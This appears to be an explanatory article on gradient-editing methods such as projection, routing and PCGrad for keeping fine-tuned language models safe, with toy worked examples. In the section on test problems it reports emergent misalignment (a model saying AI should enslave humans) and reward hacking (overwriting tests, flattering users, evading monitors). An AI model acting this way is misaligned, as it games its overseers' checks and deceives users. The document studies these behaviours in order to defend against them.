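# Projecting out or rerouting unwanted gradients when fine-tuning a model for safety

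## What does it mean to edit a gradient during fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to give it a skill, a style or knowledge of some domain. These examples can also teach the model things that nobody intended. A customer's file of support dialogues may include a few helpful answers to dangerous requests, and a set of programming exercises may give full marks to code that passes its tests by cheating. At each training step, the computer calculates the gradient, a long list of numbers, and uses it to update the model's parameters. Editing the gradient means changing those numbers before the update.

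Most attention has gone to three such edits. Erasing leaves out a bad example's gradient. Projecting subtracts the part of the gradient that lies along an unwanted direction. Routing sends a bad example's gradient into extra parameters, which the developer deletes before anyone uses the model.

### From loss to update step

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, often billions of numbers, written together as θ. The loss L(θ) is a single number for how badly the model does on some training text. For language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over the text. The gradient g has one entry per parameter and records how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. If an entry is 3, raising the parameter by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003. Since the gradient points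 uphill, training steps against it:

θ ← θ − ηg

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step length. The gradient of a batch is the average of the gradients of its examples, so a developer can change one example's gradient without changing the others.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts and the responses the model should give. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as applying the original training loss to new data, with the prompts masked out so that the model learns to write responses rather than predict users' questions. The learning rate is typically ten to a hundred times smaller than in the original training.

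Reinforcement learning starts without model responses to copy. The model writes its own, and a reward model or a checking program scores them. The update then has the form

Δθ ∝ Ψ ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives response a to prompt s. The gradient ∇ log π points in the direction that makes the response more likely. Ψ is a score, commonly how much better the response did than the average response to the same prompt. A positive score makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. (The sign convention differs from the one above only because reward is something to maximize; put a minus sign in front and it becomes a loss.) Each response still contributes its own gradient, so the same edits apply. But the model is now producing its own training data, and a trick that earns reward will turn up more often in the next batch.

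Many fine-tuning runs leave the original parameters alone and train a small add-on, called an adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each large weight matrix W₀ and trained two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they added to it, so the layer uses W₀ + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first, and subtracting BA later restores the original weights exactly. Routing also depends on being able to remove what is stored in separate parameters.

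### Inner product, cosine and projection

Projecting, and some ways of erasing, use the inner product to measure how far two vectors point the same way. The inner product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results: g·h = g₁h₁ + g₂h₂ + … If g is the gradient of one loss and h the gradient of another, a small training step of −ηg changes the second loss by about −η(g·h). A positive inner product therefore means that training on the first task also helps the second, while a negative one means that the step raises the second loss and the gradients conflict. Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine of the angle between them, which does not depend on how large either gradient is. The cosine runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction).

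Take a toy model with three parameters, an example whose gradient is g = (3, 4, 0), and an unwanted direction u = (1, 0, 0). The inner product is 3. The gradient has length 5 and u has length 1, so the cosine is 0.6. The part of g that lies along u is (g·u)u = (3, 0, 0), and orthogonal projection subtracts it:

g' = g − (g·u)u = (3, 4, 0) − (3, 0, 0) = (0, 4, 0)

The result is perpendicular to u. The formula assumes that u has length 1; otherwise, one must divide the subtracted term by the squared length of u. Projecting out a subspace means subtracting one such term for each vector in a set of mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.

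Projection reduces how much each step lowers the example's loss. A small step against the full gradient g lowers the loss by about 25η, where 25 is the squared length of g. A step against the projected gradient g' lowers it by about 16η. The fraction lost is 9/25, or 0.36, which is the squared cosine of the angle between g and the unwanted direction. This fraction is close to zero when the two are nearly at right angles and close to one when they point almost the same way.

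Some methods project only when gradients conflict. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the gradient of the user's task with the gradient of a safety loss, and edits the task gradient only if their inner product is negative. PCGrad, an earlier method from multi-task learning, applies the same test to pairs of tasks. Suppose the safety gradient in the toy model is (−1, 0, 0). Its inner product with the task gradient (3, 4, 0) is −3, so an ordinary step would raise the safety loss, and projection again gives (0, 4, 0). If the safety gradient were (1, 0, 0), the ordinary step would lower the safety loss, and the method would leave the task gradient unchanged.

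These guarantees hold for small steps against the edited gradient. But most developers pass the gradient through an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. Rescaling the entries separately can change the vector's direction, so it may no longer be perpendicular to u.

### One gradient, three edits

Erasing turns (3, 4, 0) into (0, 0, 0). This removes the unwanted 3, but also the 4, which might have taught the model something useful. To erase, a developer must know which examples are bad. Reading them isn't always enough, because data that looks harmless can also weaken a model's safety training. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each example by the inner product of the gradient step it would cause and the gradient of a safety score. The safety score compares how strongly the model leans towards starting its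 reply to a harmful request with "I" (as in a refusal) or with "Sure". Before the final fine-tune, *GradShield* drops the examples whose steps would lower the safety score most. So erasing can use gradients too, but only to decide whether to keep or drop each whole example.

Projecting gives (0, 4, 0). The developer can apply the same subtraction to every batch without labelling any examples, but must know which direction is bad. If the developer picks (0, 0, 1) by mistake, the inner product is zero and the edit leaves the gradient unchanged. If the unwanted behaviour lies along (0.6, 0.8, 0), the whole gradient points that way, so projecting has the same effect as erasing it.

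The projection methods differ mainly in where the direction comes from. Yi and colleagues recompute it at every step from a small trusted set of harmful prompts with safe answers. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) extracts it from a first, ordinary LoRA fine-tune that is then discarded. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead specifies the good directions and keeps only those, by confining gradients to a clean reference subspace.

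To illustrate routing, we can add two parameters to the toy model. If the example's gradient on all five parameters is (3, 4, 0 | 2, 1), with the added ones after the bar, routing changes it to (0, 0, 0 | 2, 1), so the update changes only the added parameters. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the technique as a mask on the backward pass, the stage that computes gradients. The model's predictions during training still use every parameter. After training, the developer deletes the added parameters, which is called ablation.

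The developer must decide beforehand which examples to send where, which seems to require the same knowledge as erasing. After this one step, deleting the added parameters leaves the main weights exactly as erasing would have, so any advantage must come from later steps. In those steps, the added parameters can already produce the unwanted behaviour while they are switched on, so an unlabelled example of it may change the main weights less. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. If it holds, routing can work with labels that are too incomplete for erasing.

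### Three problems that serve as tests

Companies let customers upload data and fine-tune a model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests. Providers don't repeat the expensive safety training afterwards. As *SafeTuneBed* (2025) points out, they implicitly assume that the refusals will survive, but the refusals are often lost. The usual test, described in, for example, *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), mixes a fraction p of harmful request-and-answer pairs into a benign dataset. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model with no defence on 1,000 examples. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the model gave unsafe responses to about 35% of harmful test prompts. When 25% were harmful, the figure was about 54%. Accuracy on the customer's task stayed at about 94% in both cases, so it didn't reveal the damage.

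**Emergent misalignment** is broad misbehaviour caused by fine-tuning on narrow data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans; the original model never did. Unlike in the loss of safety just described, the model typically still refused openly harmful requests. The effect did not appear when the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, restrict the term to misbehaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the training domain, in both prompt and content, and that isn't simply a loss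 of capability. The size of the effect is hard to determine, because Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the dataset. Erasing is also awkward here because all 6,000 answers in the insecure-code dataset are insecure, so dropping the bad examples leaves nothing to train on.

**Reward hacking** occurs when a model in reinforcement learning earns high reward in a way its developer did not intend. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats it as the kind of specification gaming (satisfying the letter of an objective but missing its point) that targets the reward or measurement itself. The training environments in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* include a coding task where the model can overwrite the tests and a medical chat where it can earn reward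 by flattering the user. Developers can use a monitor, which is a classifier or another language model, to flag suspicious responses, then either lower their reward or filter them out of training. But monitors make systematic mistakes, so a penalty can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and filtering leaves those missed examples in training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the monitor to determine which parameters each response may update, and leaves the reward unchanged.

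### What to compare

Gradient-editing methods can be compared by whether repeated edited steps converge, and to what point. An edited gradient is generally not the gradient of any single loss, so the usual guarantees for gradient descent do not automatically apply. In the toy model, if the gradient becomes (3, 0, 0), projection leaves (0, 0, 0) and training stops, even though the task loss could still fall. With two objectives, the natural place to stop is a Pareto stationary point, from which no small step improves both. There are usually many such points, so methods can differ in whether they reach one and in which one they reach.

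The obvious alternative to projection is to trade off safety against task performance with a weighted sum of losses, training on the task loss plus ρ times a safety loss. If the task gradient is (3, 4, 0) and the safety gradient is (−1, 0, 0), the summed gradient is (3 − ρ, 4, 0). At ρ = 3 this equals the projected gradient, (0, 4, 0). For a single step, then, projecting away from a conflicting gradient is the same as using a weighted sum with a particular weight. With projection, that weight changes from step to step, and whether this works better than a well-chosen fixed weight is an empirical question.

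A model can do well on the customer's data while losing other capabilities, such as mathematics or following instructions. When safety training causes this loss, it is called the alignment tax. Editing gradients can cause it in several ways. Erasing may discard useful examples, projecting can remove a direction that the model needs for something else, and routing can put useful skills into parameters that the developer later deletes.

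The last criterion is whether the behaviour comes back. It can return during the same run, because blocking one gradient direction still lets the weights change in others, and the training data still reinforces the behaviour. It can also return later if someone fine-tunes the finished model again without editing the gradients.

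## How do multi-task optimizers handle conflicting gradients, and where do they converge?

Researchers in multi-task learning, where one model learns several tasks at once, each with its own loss, were projecting gradients before anyone applied the idea to safety. The default is to train on the sum of the losses, but then a gradient much larger than the others largely determines each update. PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad use other ways to combine the gradients instead of simply summing them. Each has a theorem about where training converges, but these theorems guarantee little about any single loss.

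### PCGrad

PCGrad is short for "projecting conflicting gradients". Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, defined the update as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient of each task's loss separately.
2. Compare a copy of each gradient gᵢ with the original gradients of the other tasks, in random order. Whenever its inner product with some gⱼ is negative, subtract the part along gⱼ: gᵢ ← gᵢ − (gᵢ·gⱼ / |gⱼ|²) gⱼ.
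3. Add up the edited copies and pass the sum to the optimizer.

The toy gradients (3, 4, 0) for the task and (−1, 0, 0) for safety conflict, and a step against their plain sum, (2, 4, 0), raises the safety loss. PCGrad projects the task gradient to (0, 4, 0) as before, but also projects the safety gradient to (−0.64, 0.48, 0). Their sum, (−0.64, 4.48, 0), has a positive inner product with both original gradients (16 for the task and 0.64 for safety), so a small step against it lowers both losses.

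With two tasks, a small PCGrad step never raises either loss. With three or more it can, because removing the conflict with one task's gradient may bring back a conflict with another that was removed earlier. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, note that PCGrad needs to process the tasks in random order to work well. They take this as a hint that removing the "conflicting" part of a gradient isn't always correct.

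The convergence theorem covers two tasks. Both losses must be convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no local minima that aren't global. The gradient of the joint loss (the sum of the two) must not change too fast: between any two points it may differ by at most M times the distance between them. If the step size η is at most 1/M, Yu and colleagues proved, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the joint loss or to a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed, with a cosine of −1. The proof shows that each step taken during a conflict lowers the joint loss by at least

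½ η (1 − cos²φ) |g|²

where φ is the angle between the two gradients and g is their sum. As the cosine approaches −1 this bound shrinks to zero, and at −1 the update itself is zero.

Yu and colleagues expected task gradients to point in exactly opposite directions only rarely in practice, because sampling random batches makes each gradient noisy. They also proved a convergence result for non-convex losses, in which training reaches either a point where the gradients are exactly opposed or one where the joint gradient is nearly zero. The speed of convergence depends on how far the cosine between the task gradients stays from −1.

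### When one projected step beats a plain one

Conflicting gradients alone don't raise the joint loss, because a small enough step against the summed gradient always lowers it. Yu and colleagues attribute the harm to three conditions occurring together, which they call the "tragic triad": the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the joint loss curves sharply. The longer gradient then dominates the step, and the curvature makes that step help the dominant task less, and harm the other task more, than the gradients predict.

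Their second theorem gives conditions under which a single PCGrad step reaches a joint loss at least as low as a plain step of the same size. It doesn't assume convexity. Let ℓ be a lower bound on the curvature along the plain step, with ℓ ≤ M. The conditions are:

- cos φ ≤ −Φ, where Φ = 2|g₁||g₂| / (|g₁|² + |g₂|²). Φ is 1 for gradients of equal length and falls towards 0 as their lengths diverge.
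- ℓ ≥ ξM, where ξ = (1 − cos²φ) |g₁ − g₂|² / |g₁ + g₂|².
- η ≥ 2 / (ℓ − ξM).

The last condition makes the step at least 2/M, twice the largest step that the convergence theorem allows, so the two theorems never apply to the same step. It also makes the plain gradient step at least 2/ℓ, and by a bound in the same proof, a plain step that long overshoots and doesn't lower the joint loss. The theorem therefore compares PCGrad with a plain step that doesn't lower the loss, a problem that reducing the learning rate could also fix.

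The toy gradients don't meet these conditions. They conflict enough, with a cosine of −0.6 and a Φ of about 0.38, but ξ is about 1.02, and no curvature can satisfy the second condition when ξ exceeds 1. When one gradient is five times as long as the other, ξ becomes small only if they point in almost opposite directions. At a cosine of −0.95, it is about 0.21.

PCGrad can also beat the plain summed gradient with small steps when the conflict is mild, but sometimes only because its update is longer. If the two gradients have equal length, the PCGrad update is the plain sum multiplied by 1 − cos φ. At a cosine of −0.5, it points in the same direction as the plain update and is 50% longer, so a 50% higher learning rate would have the same effect.

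Yu and colleagues reported that PCGrad produced gains of more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, their loss curves suggested that it reduced overfitting more than it sped up training.

### MGDA and CAGrad

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri developed before PCGrad, looks for an update that helps every task. It gives the task gradients non-negative weights that add up to 1, and chooses the weights that make the weighted average as short as possible:

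minimize |w₁g₁ + w₂g₂|², with w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁, w₂ ≥ 0

The result points in the direction that most speeds up the decrease of whichever loss falls slowest. For the toy gradients, the weights are 1/8 for the task and 7/8 for safety, and the update is (−0.5, 0.5, 0). Its inner product with each gradient is 0.5, so both losses fall equally fast, but the task loss falls 32 times more slowly than under PCGrad.

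MGDA favours the shortest gradient, and if any gradient is zero, the update is zero. In a semi-supervised image classification test with 500 labelled images, Liu and colleagues found that adding MGDA cut accuracy from 67% to 49% because it prioritised the auxiliary tasks over the main classification task.

MGDA finds a direction that improves every loss whenever one exists, and stops at a Pareto stationary point, where none does. *MGDA Converges Under Generalized Smoothness, Provably* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proves that it reaches such a point even if the curvature grows with the length of the gradient, as it does in transformers. Reducing the weighted gradient to length ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples with exact gradients and 1/ε⁴ with noisy ones. The noisy case requires two independent samples per step because calculating the weights and the update from the same batch biases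 the direction.

CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent) is a compromise between MGDA and ordinary averaging. Liu and colleagues start from the average gradient g₀ and search nearby for an update d that does better by the worst-off task:

maximize the smallest gᵢ·d, subject to |d − g₀| ≤ c|g₀|

At c = 0, CAGrad is ordinary gradient descent on the average loss, and for very large c it approaches MGDA. In the toy model, the average gradient is (1, 2, 0), and updating with it raises the safety loss. With c = 0.5, CAGrad changes it to about (−0.12, 2, 0), which lowers the safety loss very slightly and the task loss a lot.

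If c is below 1, the update d stays close enough to the average gradient g₀ to lower the average loss. With a step size η of at most 1/H, where H limits how fast the gradients change, each step lowers the average loss by at least ½η(1 − c²)|g₀|². CAGrad therefore converges to a stationary point of the average loss, even if the losses aren't convex. If c is 1 or more, the theorem only guarantees that any point where the update is zero is Pareto stationary.

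CAGrad has the strongest guarantee of the three, but equal-weight averaging is meant to reach the same kind of point, so any benefit must come from the optimization path. On ten simulated robot tasks, Liu and colleagues measured success rates of 49% for ordinary multi-task training, 72% for PCGrad and 83% for CAGrad. Later comparisons found that well-tuned weighted sums of the task losses often do as well as such methods.

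Storing a full gradient for every objective, as these rules require, is a practical problem for language models. In *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid this by applying the rules separately to each block of parameters. They fine-tuned four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on eight languages. MGDA, CAGrad and PCGrad all beat ordinary fine-tuning with language-balanced batches, by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average across the training languages. They proved convergence for their versions of MGDA and CAGrad but not PCGrad, but the three scored within 0.7 points of one another on every model.

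### Why Pareto stationarity is a weak guarantee

A point is Pareto stationary if some weighted average of the gradients is zero, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. This is a necessary condition for Pareto optimality, where no other point improves one loss without worsening another. But it doesn't determine how the losses compare.

Take a model with two parameters, x and y. The task loss is ½(x² + y²), with its minimum at (0, 0). The safety loss is ½((x − 2)² + y²), with its minimum at (2, 0). The gradients are

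g_task = (x, y) and g_safe = (x − 2, y)

At any point (x, 0) between the two minima, the gradients are (x, 0) and (x − 2, 0), which point in opposite directions. Weights of (2 − x)/2 and x/2 make them cancel, so the whole segment between the minima is Pareto stationary. PCGrad stops at any point strictly between the minima, because projecting each gradient away from the other leaves zero. The safety loss is 1.62 at (0.2, 0) and 0.02 at (1.8, 0). Both points satisfy the convergence theorem, although the joint loss has its only minimum at (1, 0).

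Where training stops depends on the starting point. With very small steps, PCGrad goes from (0.2, 0.6) to (0.5, 0), and from (1.8, 0.6) to (1.5, 0). MGDA goes straight to the nearest point on the segment, so from (0.2, 0.6) it goes to (0.2, 0). In this example, PCGrad reaches the joint minimum only if it starts on the line x = 1. It usually stops elsewhere, an outcome that Yu and colleagues considered unlikely.

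Noise helps, as they expected. If both gradients carry small, independent errors of equal size at right angles to the segment, PCGrad drifts towards (1, 0) on average. But the drift is proportional to the variance of the errors, so it can be very slow.

Applying the rules separately to each block of parameters weakens the condition further. If the minima were at (0, 0) and (2, 2) and each parameter were its own block, every point in the square between them would count as stationary.

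### Projecting only the task gradient

Safety methods often treat the two losses unequally. Suppose that a developer projects only the task gradient, as in *SafeGrad*, and then adds the safety gradient back in full. During a conflict, the update is

d = g_task − (g_task·g_safe / |g_safe|²) g_safe + g_safe

On the segment, the projected task gradient is zero, so only the safety gradient remains. Training no longer stops there but moves towards (2, 0), and each step closes a fraction η of the remaining gap.

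At exactly (2, 0), the safety gradient is zero, so projection leaves the task gradient of (2, 0) unchanged. The next step therefore moves the model 2η away from the safety minimum. There the gradients conflict again, so projection removes the task gradient and the safety gradient slowly pulls the model back. With noisy gradients this cycle repeats, and training hovers around the safety minimum at a distance that shrinks as the learning rate decreases.

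By contrast, a weighted sum of the task loss plus ρ times the safety loss has its minimum at x = 2ρ/(1 + ρ), which is 1.5 for ρ = 3 and 1.9 for ρ = 19. It reaches 2 only in the limit as ρ goes to infinity. The one-sided rule therefore acts like an infinite safety weight in this example, even though any single step looks mild. The table shows where each rule ends, starting from (0.2, 0.6) with very small steps.

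| Rule | End point | Task loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, or CAGrad with c < 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 0) | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0) | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| Task gradient projected, no safety gradient added | (0.1, 0) | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| Task gradient projected, safety gradient added | hovers near (2, 0) | about 2 | about 0 |

Without the safety gradient, the model moves along a circle centered at (2, 0) until it hits the segment. The safety loss stays at its starting value of 1.8, since projection alone can preserve safety but can't restore it.

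The result is much better for the task if many points are equally safe. Suppose the safety loss is zero everywhere within a distance of 1 from (2, 0) and rises outside that disc. Inside the disc there is no safety gradient, so the model follows the task gradient. At the edge, projection removes the part that points outwards, and the model slides along the edge to (1, 0). The task loss there is 0.5 instead of 2, the lowest in the safe region. Large networks may well be closer to this case, since many parameter settings can produce the same refusals.

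The usual safety loss, the negative log-probability of a refusal, doesn't quite have such a flat region. It keeps falling as the model becomes more confident and never reaches zero. Its gradient becomes tiny but still has a direction, and projection depends only on that direction. A model that already refuses almost perfectly can therefore lose as much of its task gradient as one that refuses badly.

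### Methods that rank the losses

The one-sided rule has relatives in continual learning, where a model learns tasks one after another and tends to forget the early ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed GEM, which stores a few examples of each past task. At every step it calculates their gradients gₖ and replaces the new task's gradient g with the closest vector g̃ that conflicts with none of them:

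minimize ½|g̃ − g|², subject to g̃·gₖ ≥ 0 for every past task k

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. An equivalent version has one unknown per past task instead of one per parameter, which in one experiment meant at most 20 unknowns instead of about 1.1 million. GEM relies on the stored examples being representative and on steps small enough for the loss to be nearly linear. On 20 tasks made from rotated images of digits, its average accuracy after one pass through the data was 86%, compared with 53% for the same network trained the ordinary way.

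A-GEM requires less computation than GEM because it replaces the separate constraints with a single one. *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning* (2019) explains that A-GEM uses the gradient on a random sample of examples from all the old tasks, so it needs only one projection. According to *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019), A-GEM protects the old tasks only on average, whereas GEM protects each one. With one averaged safety gradient, a model could similarly get worse at refusing one kind of request while it gets better at refusing another.

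Both methods use the old gradients only as constraints and never to take descent steps, as in the fourth row of the table. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) attributes GEM's disappointing performance to this and argues that GEM should also optimize the joint loss on the stored examples.

Dynamic barrier descent demands progress on the constraint too. Gong, Liu and Liu (2021), in *Automatic and Harmless Regularization with Constrained and Lexicographic Optimization*, designed it for ranked losses. In lexicographic optimization, the second loss only matters among the points that minimize the first. With safety ranked first, the update is

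d = g_task + λ g_safe, where λ = max(0, β − g_task·g_safe / |g_safe|²)

The update d is the vector closest to the task gradient that satisfies d·g_safe ≥ β|g_safe|². *Stochastic Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses "barrier" to mean this lower bound. At β = 0, the rule is A-GEM. At β = 1, when the gradients conflict, it is the same as projecting the conflicting component out of the task gradient and then adding the safety gradient. When the gradients agree, it adds only as much of the safety gradient as the bound requires.

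Gong and colleagues proved convergence for general non-convex functions, but noisy gradients cause trouble near the safety minimum. At a distance δ from (2, 0) on the segment, with β = 1, λ is 2/δ, so it is 200 at a distance of 0.01. The product λ g_safe stays moderate if the gradients are exact, but with noise, a small error can completely change the direction of a short safety gradient. In *Stochastic Dynamic Barrier Perturbed Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization*, Ahmadi, Cao and colleagues (2026) stabilize the method by adding a small constant to the denominator. Their first convergence proof assumes that training rarely visits places where the priority gradient is small and the two gradients oppose each other, but the one-sided rule stays near such places. A modified method doesn't need this assumption, but its bounds are much worse, on the order of 1/ε⁸ samples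 for the task loss and 1/ε¹⁰ for the priority loss. They also discuss BLOOP, which projects one gradient to be perpendicular to the other. It has a guarantee for the priority loss but none for the loss whose gradient it projects.

A developer can also create a safe region by treating any safety loss below a chosen threshold as acceptable. *Sampling with Mollified Interaction Energy Descent* (2022) describes a form of dynamic barrier descent for such constraints. The method reduces the constrained loss where the constraint is violated, follows the main gradient where the constraint holds, or balances the two. With a threshold of 0.5 on the original quadratic safety loss, the safe region is again the disc around (2, 0), and the best point for the task is (1, 0).

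Priority-Constrained Descent (PCD) makes the strength of the constraint easier to set. Varam and AlHajri (2026), in *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal*, first divide each gradient by a running average of its length, so that typical lengths are about 1. PCD then solves

minimize ½|d − g₁|², subject to d·gⱼ ≥ τ|gⱼ|² for every secondary objective j

Here g₁ is the primary gradient, and the tolerance τ lies between 0 and 1. It sets the share of the maximum progress that each step must make on every secondary objective. With two objectives, the solution is g₁ itself if it already meets the constraint, and otherwise

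d = g₁ + (τ − g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

This is dynamic barrier descent on rescaled gradients, as Varam and AlHajri acknowledge. The toy gradients, scaled to length 1, are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). At τ = 0 the update is (0, 0.8, 0), which is the usual projection. At τ = 0.5 it is (−0.5, 0.8, 0), which makes progress on both tasks.

The name is a little misleading, because the secondary objective takes priority when the conflict is severe. For two gradients of length 1 with a negative cosine c, the primary loss keeps falling only if τ < (1 − c²)/(−c). This limit is about 0.21 at c = −0.9 and zero at c = −1. If the task is the primary objective, any positive τ therefore moves a model on the segment between the two quadratic minima to the safety minimum.

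PCD's main theorem shows that, for τ above 0, the direction d vanishes only where every objective is individually stationary. PCD therefore can't stall where gradients merely cancel, as PCGrad and MGDA can. This is useful if the losses share a minimum. If they don't, PCD has no point at which to stop, and Varam and AlHajri say that training need not converge. They prove no convergence theorem for the full algorithm, and their guarantees apply to the calculated direction, which an optimizer such as Adam can change. Their general theory also assumes that the secondary losses are convex. A language model's safety loss is not convex, but the guarantee for one small step on a smooth loss doesn't require convexity.

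Their experiments removed parts of image classifiers, with accuracy as the primary objective and a penalty for keeping groups of weights as the secondary one. One network with 80% of its parameters removed kept 73.0% accuracy under PCD, compared with 27.3% under the best weighted sum they tried and 7.4% under PCGrad. But the penalty's gradient was ten to a hundred times longer than the task's, and the two were nearly perpendicular. Varam and AlHajri attribute the failures to this difference in scale. The result therefore supports rescaling the gradients, but gives little evidence about how PCD behaves when gradients really conflict.

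With several secondary objectives, the constraints can also contradict one another. PCD then drops all of them for that step and follows the primary gradient alone. If those constraints were different kinds of safety data, the model would train without protection on the steps where they conflicted most.

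## Does editing gradients beat a weighted sum of losses?

In most careful comparisons, PCGrad, MGDA and their successors do no better than a weighted sum of losses when the developer tries several weights. But nearly all of these comparisons come from image recognition, translation and simulated robots, and the one closest to safety fine-tuning gave a mixed result.

### How a weighted sum traces a curve

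In the previous section's example with two quadratic losses, the weight ρ on the safety loss determines where training on a weighted sum ends. As ρ goes from zero to infinity, the end points trace the whole Pareto front, the set of all Pareto optimal outcomes. PCGrad and MGDA also stopped on this front, at the points where training on a weighted sum would have ended with ρ = 1/3 and ρ = 1/9, respectively.

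This holds for convex losses in general. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) states the theorem that for every point on the Pareto front, some set of weights makes that point a minimum of the weighted sum. So no other algorithm can beat a weighted sum with the right weights, if training converges.

If the front isn't convex, a weighted sum can miss parts of it. Suppose that only three models are attainable:

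| Model | Task loss | Safety loss | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | ρ |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6ρ |

C is Pareto optimal, since A and B are each worse than C on one loss. But C has a lower weighted sum than A only if ρ is above 1.5, and a lower weighted sum than B only if ρ is below 2/3, so no weighting makes C the minimum. On a plot of the two losses, C lies above the straight line from A to B.

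*Chebyshev scalarization* can also reach solutions in the non-convex part of the front, without editing gradients. It minimizes the largest weighted loss instead of the sum. With equal weights, the largest loss is 1 for A and B but 0.6 for C, so the method selects C. *Divide and Learn* (2026) uses it because it can reach such solutions, and *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found a smoothed version the most robust choice in reinforcement learning when the front was highly non-convex.

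### The case for weighted sums

Neural networks don't have convex losses, so Xin and colleagues tested the claim by experiment. They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, keeping the models small so that the two languages would compete for capacity. They varied the task weights by changing the share of French in each batch, and trained 54 models using nine shares from 10% to 90% and six learning rates. They then trained the same network for the same number of steps with PCGrad, MGDA and three other specialized methods. The results of all five methods fell on the same curve as those of the weighted sums. Such methods in effect change the task weights during training, and in most runs the weights barely changed.

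The results were different for Romanian, which had only about 600,000 training examples. One weighted sum of the Romanian and French losses did best on both languages in the test data. The specialized methods weighted the two languages almost equally and generalized worse.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) gave every task a weight of 1, without tuning the weights, and added standard techniques against overfitting and instability. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, equal weights reached an average accuracy of 90.90% and PCGrad reached 90.93%, a difference well within the error bars. PCGrad took about 35 times as long per pass through the data because it calculated 40 separate gradients.

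Kurin and colleagues also revisited the simulated robot tasks on which PCGrad had seemed much better than ordinary training. After they normalized the rewards, enlarged the store of past experience and penalized large network weights, weighting the losses equally did about as well as PCGrad on ten tasks. On 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but not significantly, and a run took nine days, compared with 15 hours for equal weighting. They believe the original PCGrad experiments had a weak baseline because they lacked reward normalization.

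They attribute the earlier gains of specialized optimizers to reduced overfitting. PCGrad and MGDA can stop before the summed loss reaches its minimum, which has a similar effect to ending training early. GradDrop, another method in their study, randomly drops gradient entries whose signs disagree between tasks. It worked equally well when they changed it to ignore the signs, so it can't have worked by resolving conflicts.

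The two studies disagree about how much the weights matter. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights good enough on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs on that dataset came from giving a weight below 0.2 to one task, whose loss was ten times larger. The second finding is more relevant to safety, because a developer has to choose a particular trade-off and can't just maximize an average.

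### Where weighted sums provably fail

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, proved that a weighted sum can miss much of the front even in a simple network. In their linear model, several regression tasks share a hidden layer with fewer units than tasks. They analysed the two extremes, where the layer has a single unit or one unit fewer than the number of tasks.

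With a single unit, a weighted sum can reach the whole front if the signs of the tasks' best linear predictions can be flipped so that no two are negatively correlated. Under mild assumptions about the shape of the front, it can't otherwise. Three predictions that all correlate negatively with one another don't meet this condition, because flipping one fixes two pairs but leaves the third negatively correlated. The attainable outcomes then form several surfaces, and a weighted sum can miss balanced solutions in the valleys where these surfaces meet, as it misses model C.

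To check this, Hu and colleagues used a one-unit network to predict three torques of a robot arm and tried 100,000 random weightings of the losses. The solutions clustered where one or two tasks did well at the expense of the rest. MGDA found balanced solutions that none of the weightings had reached.

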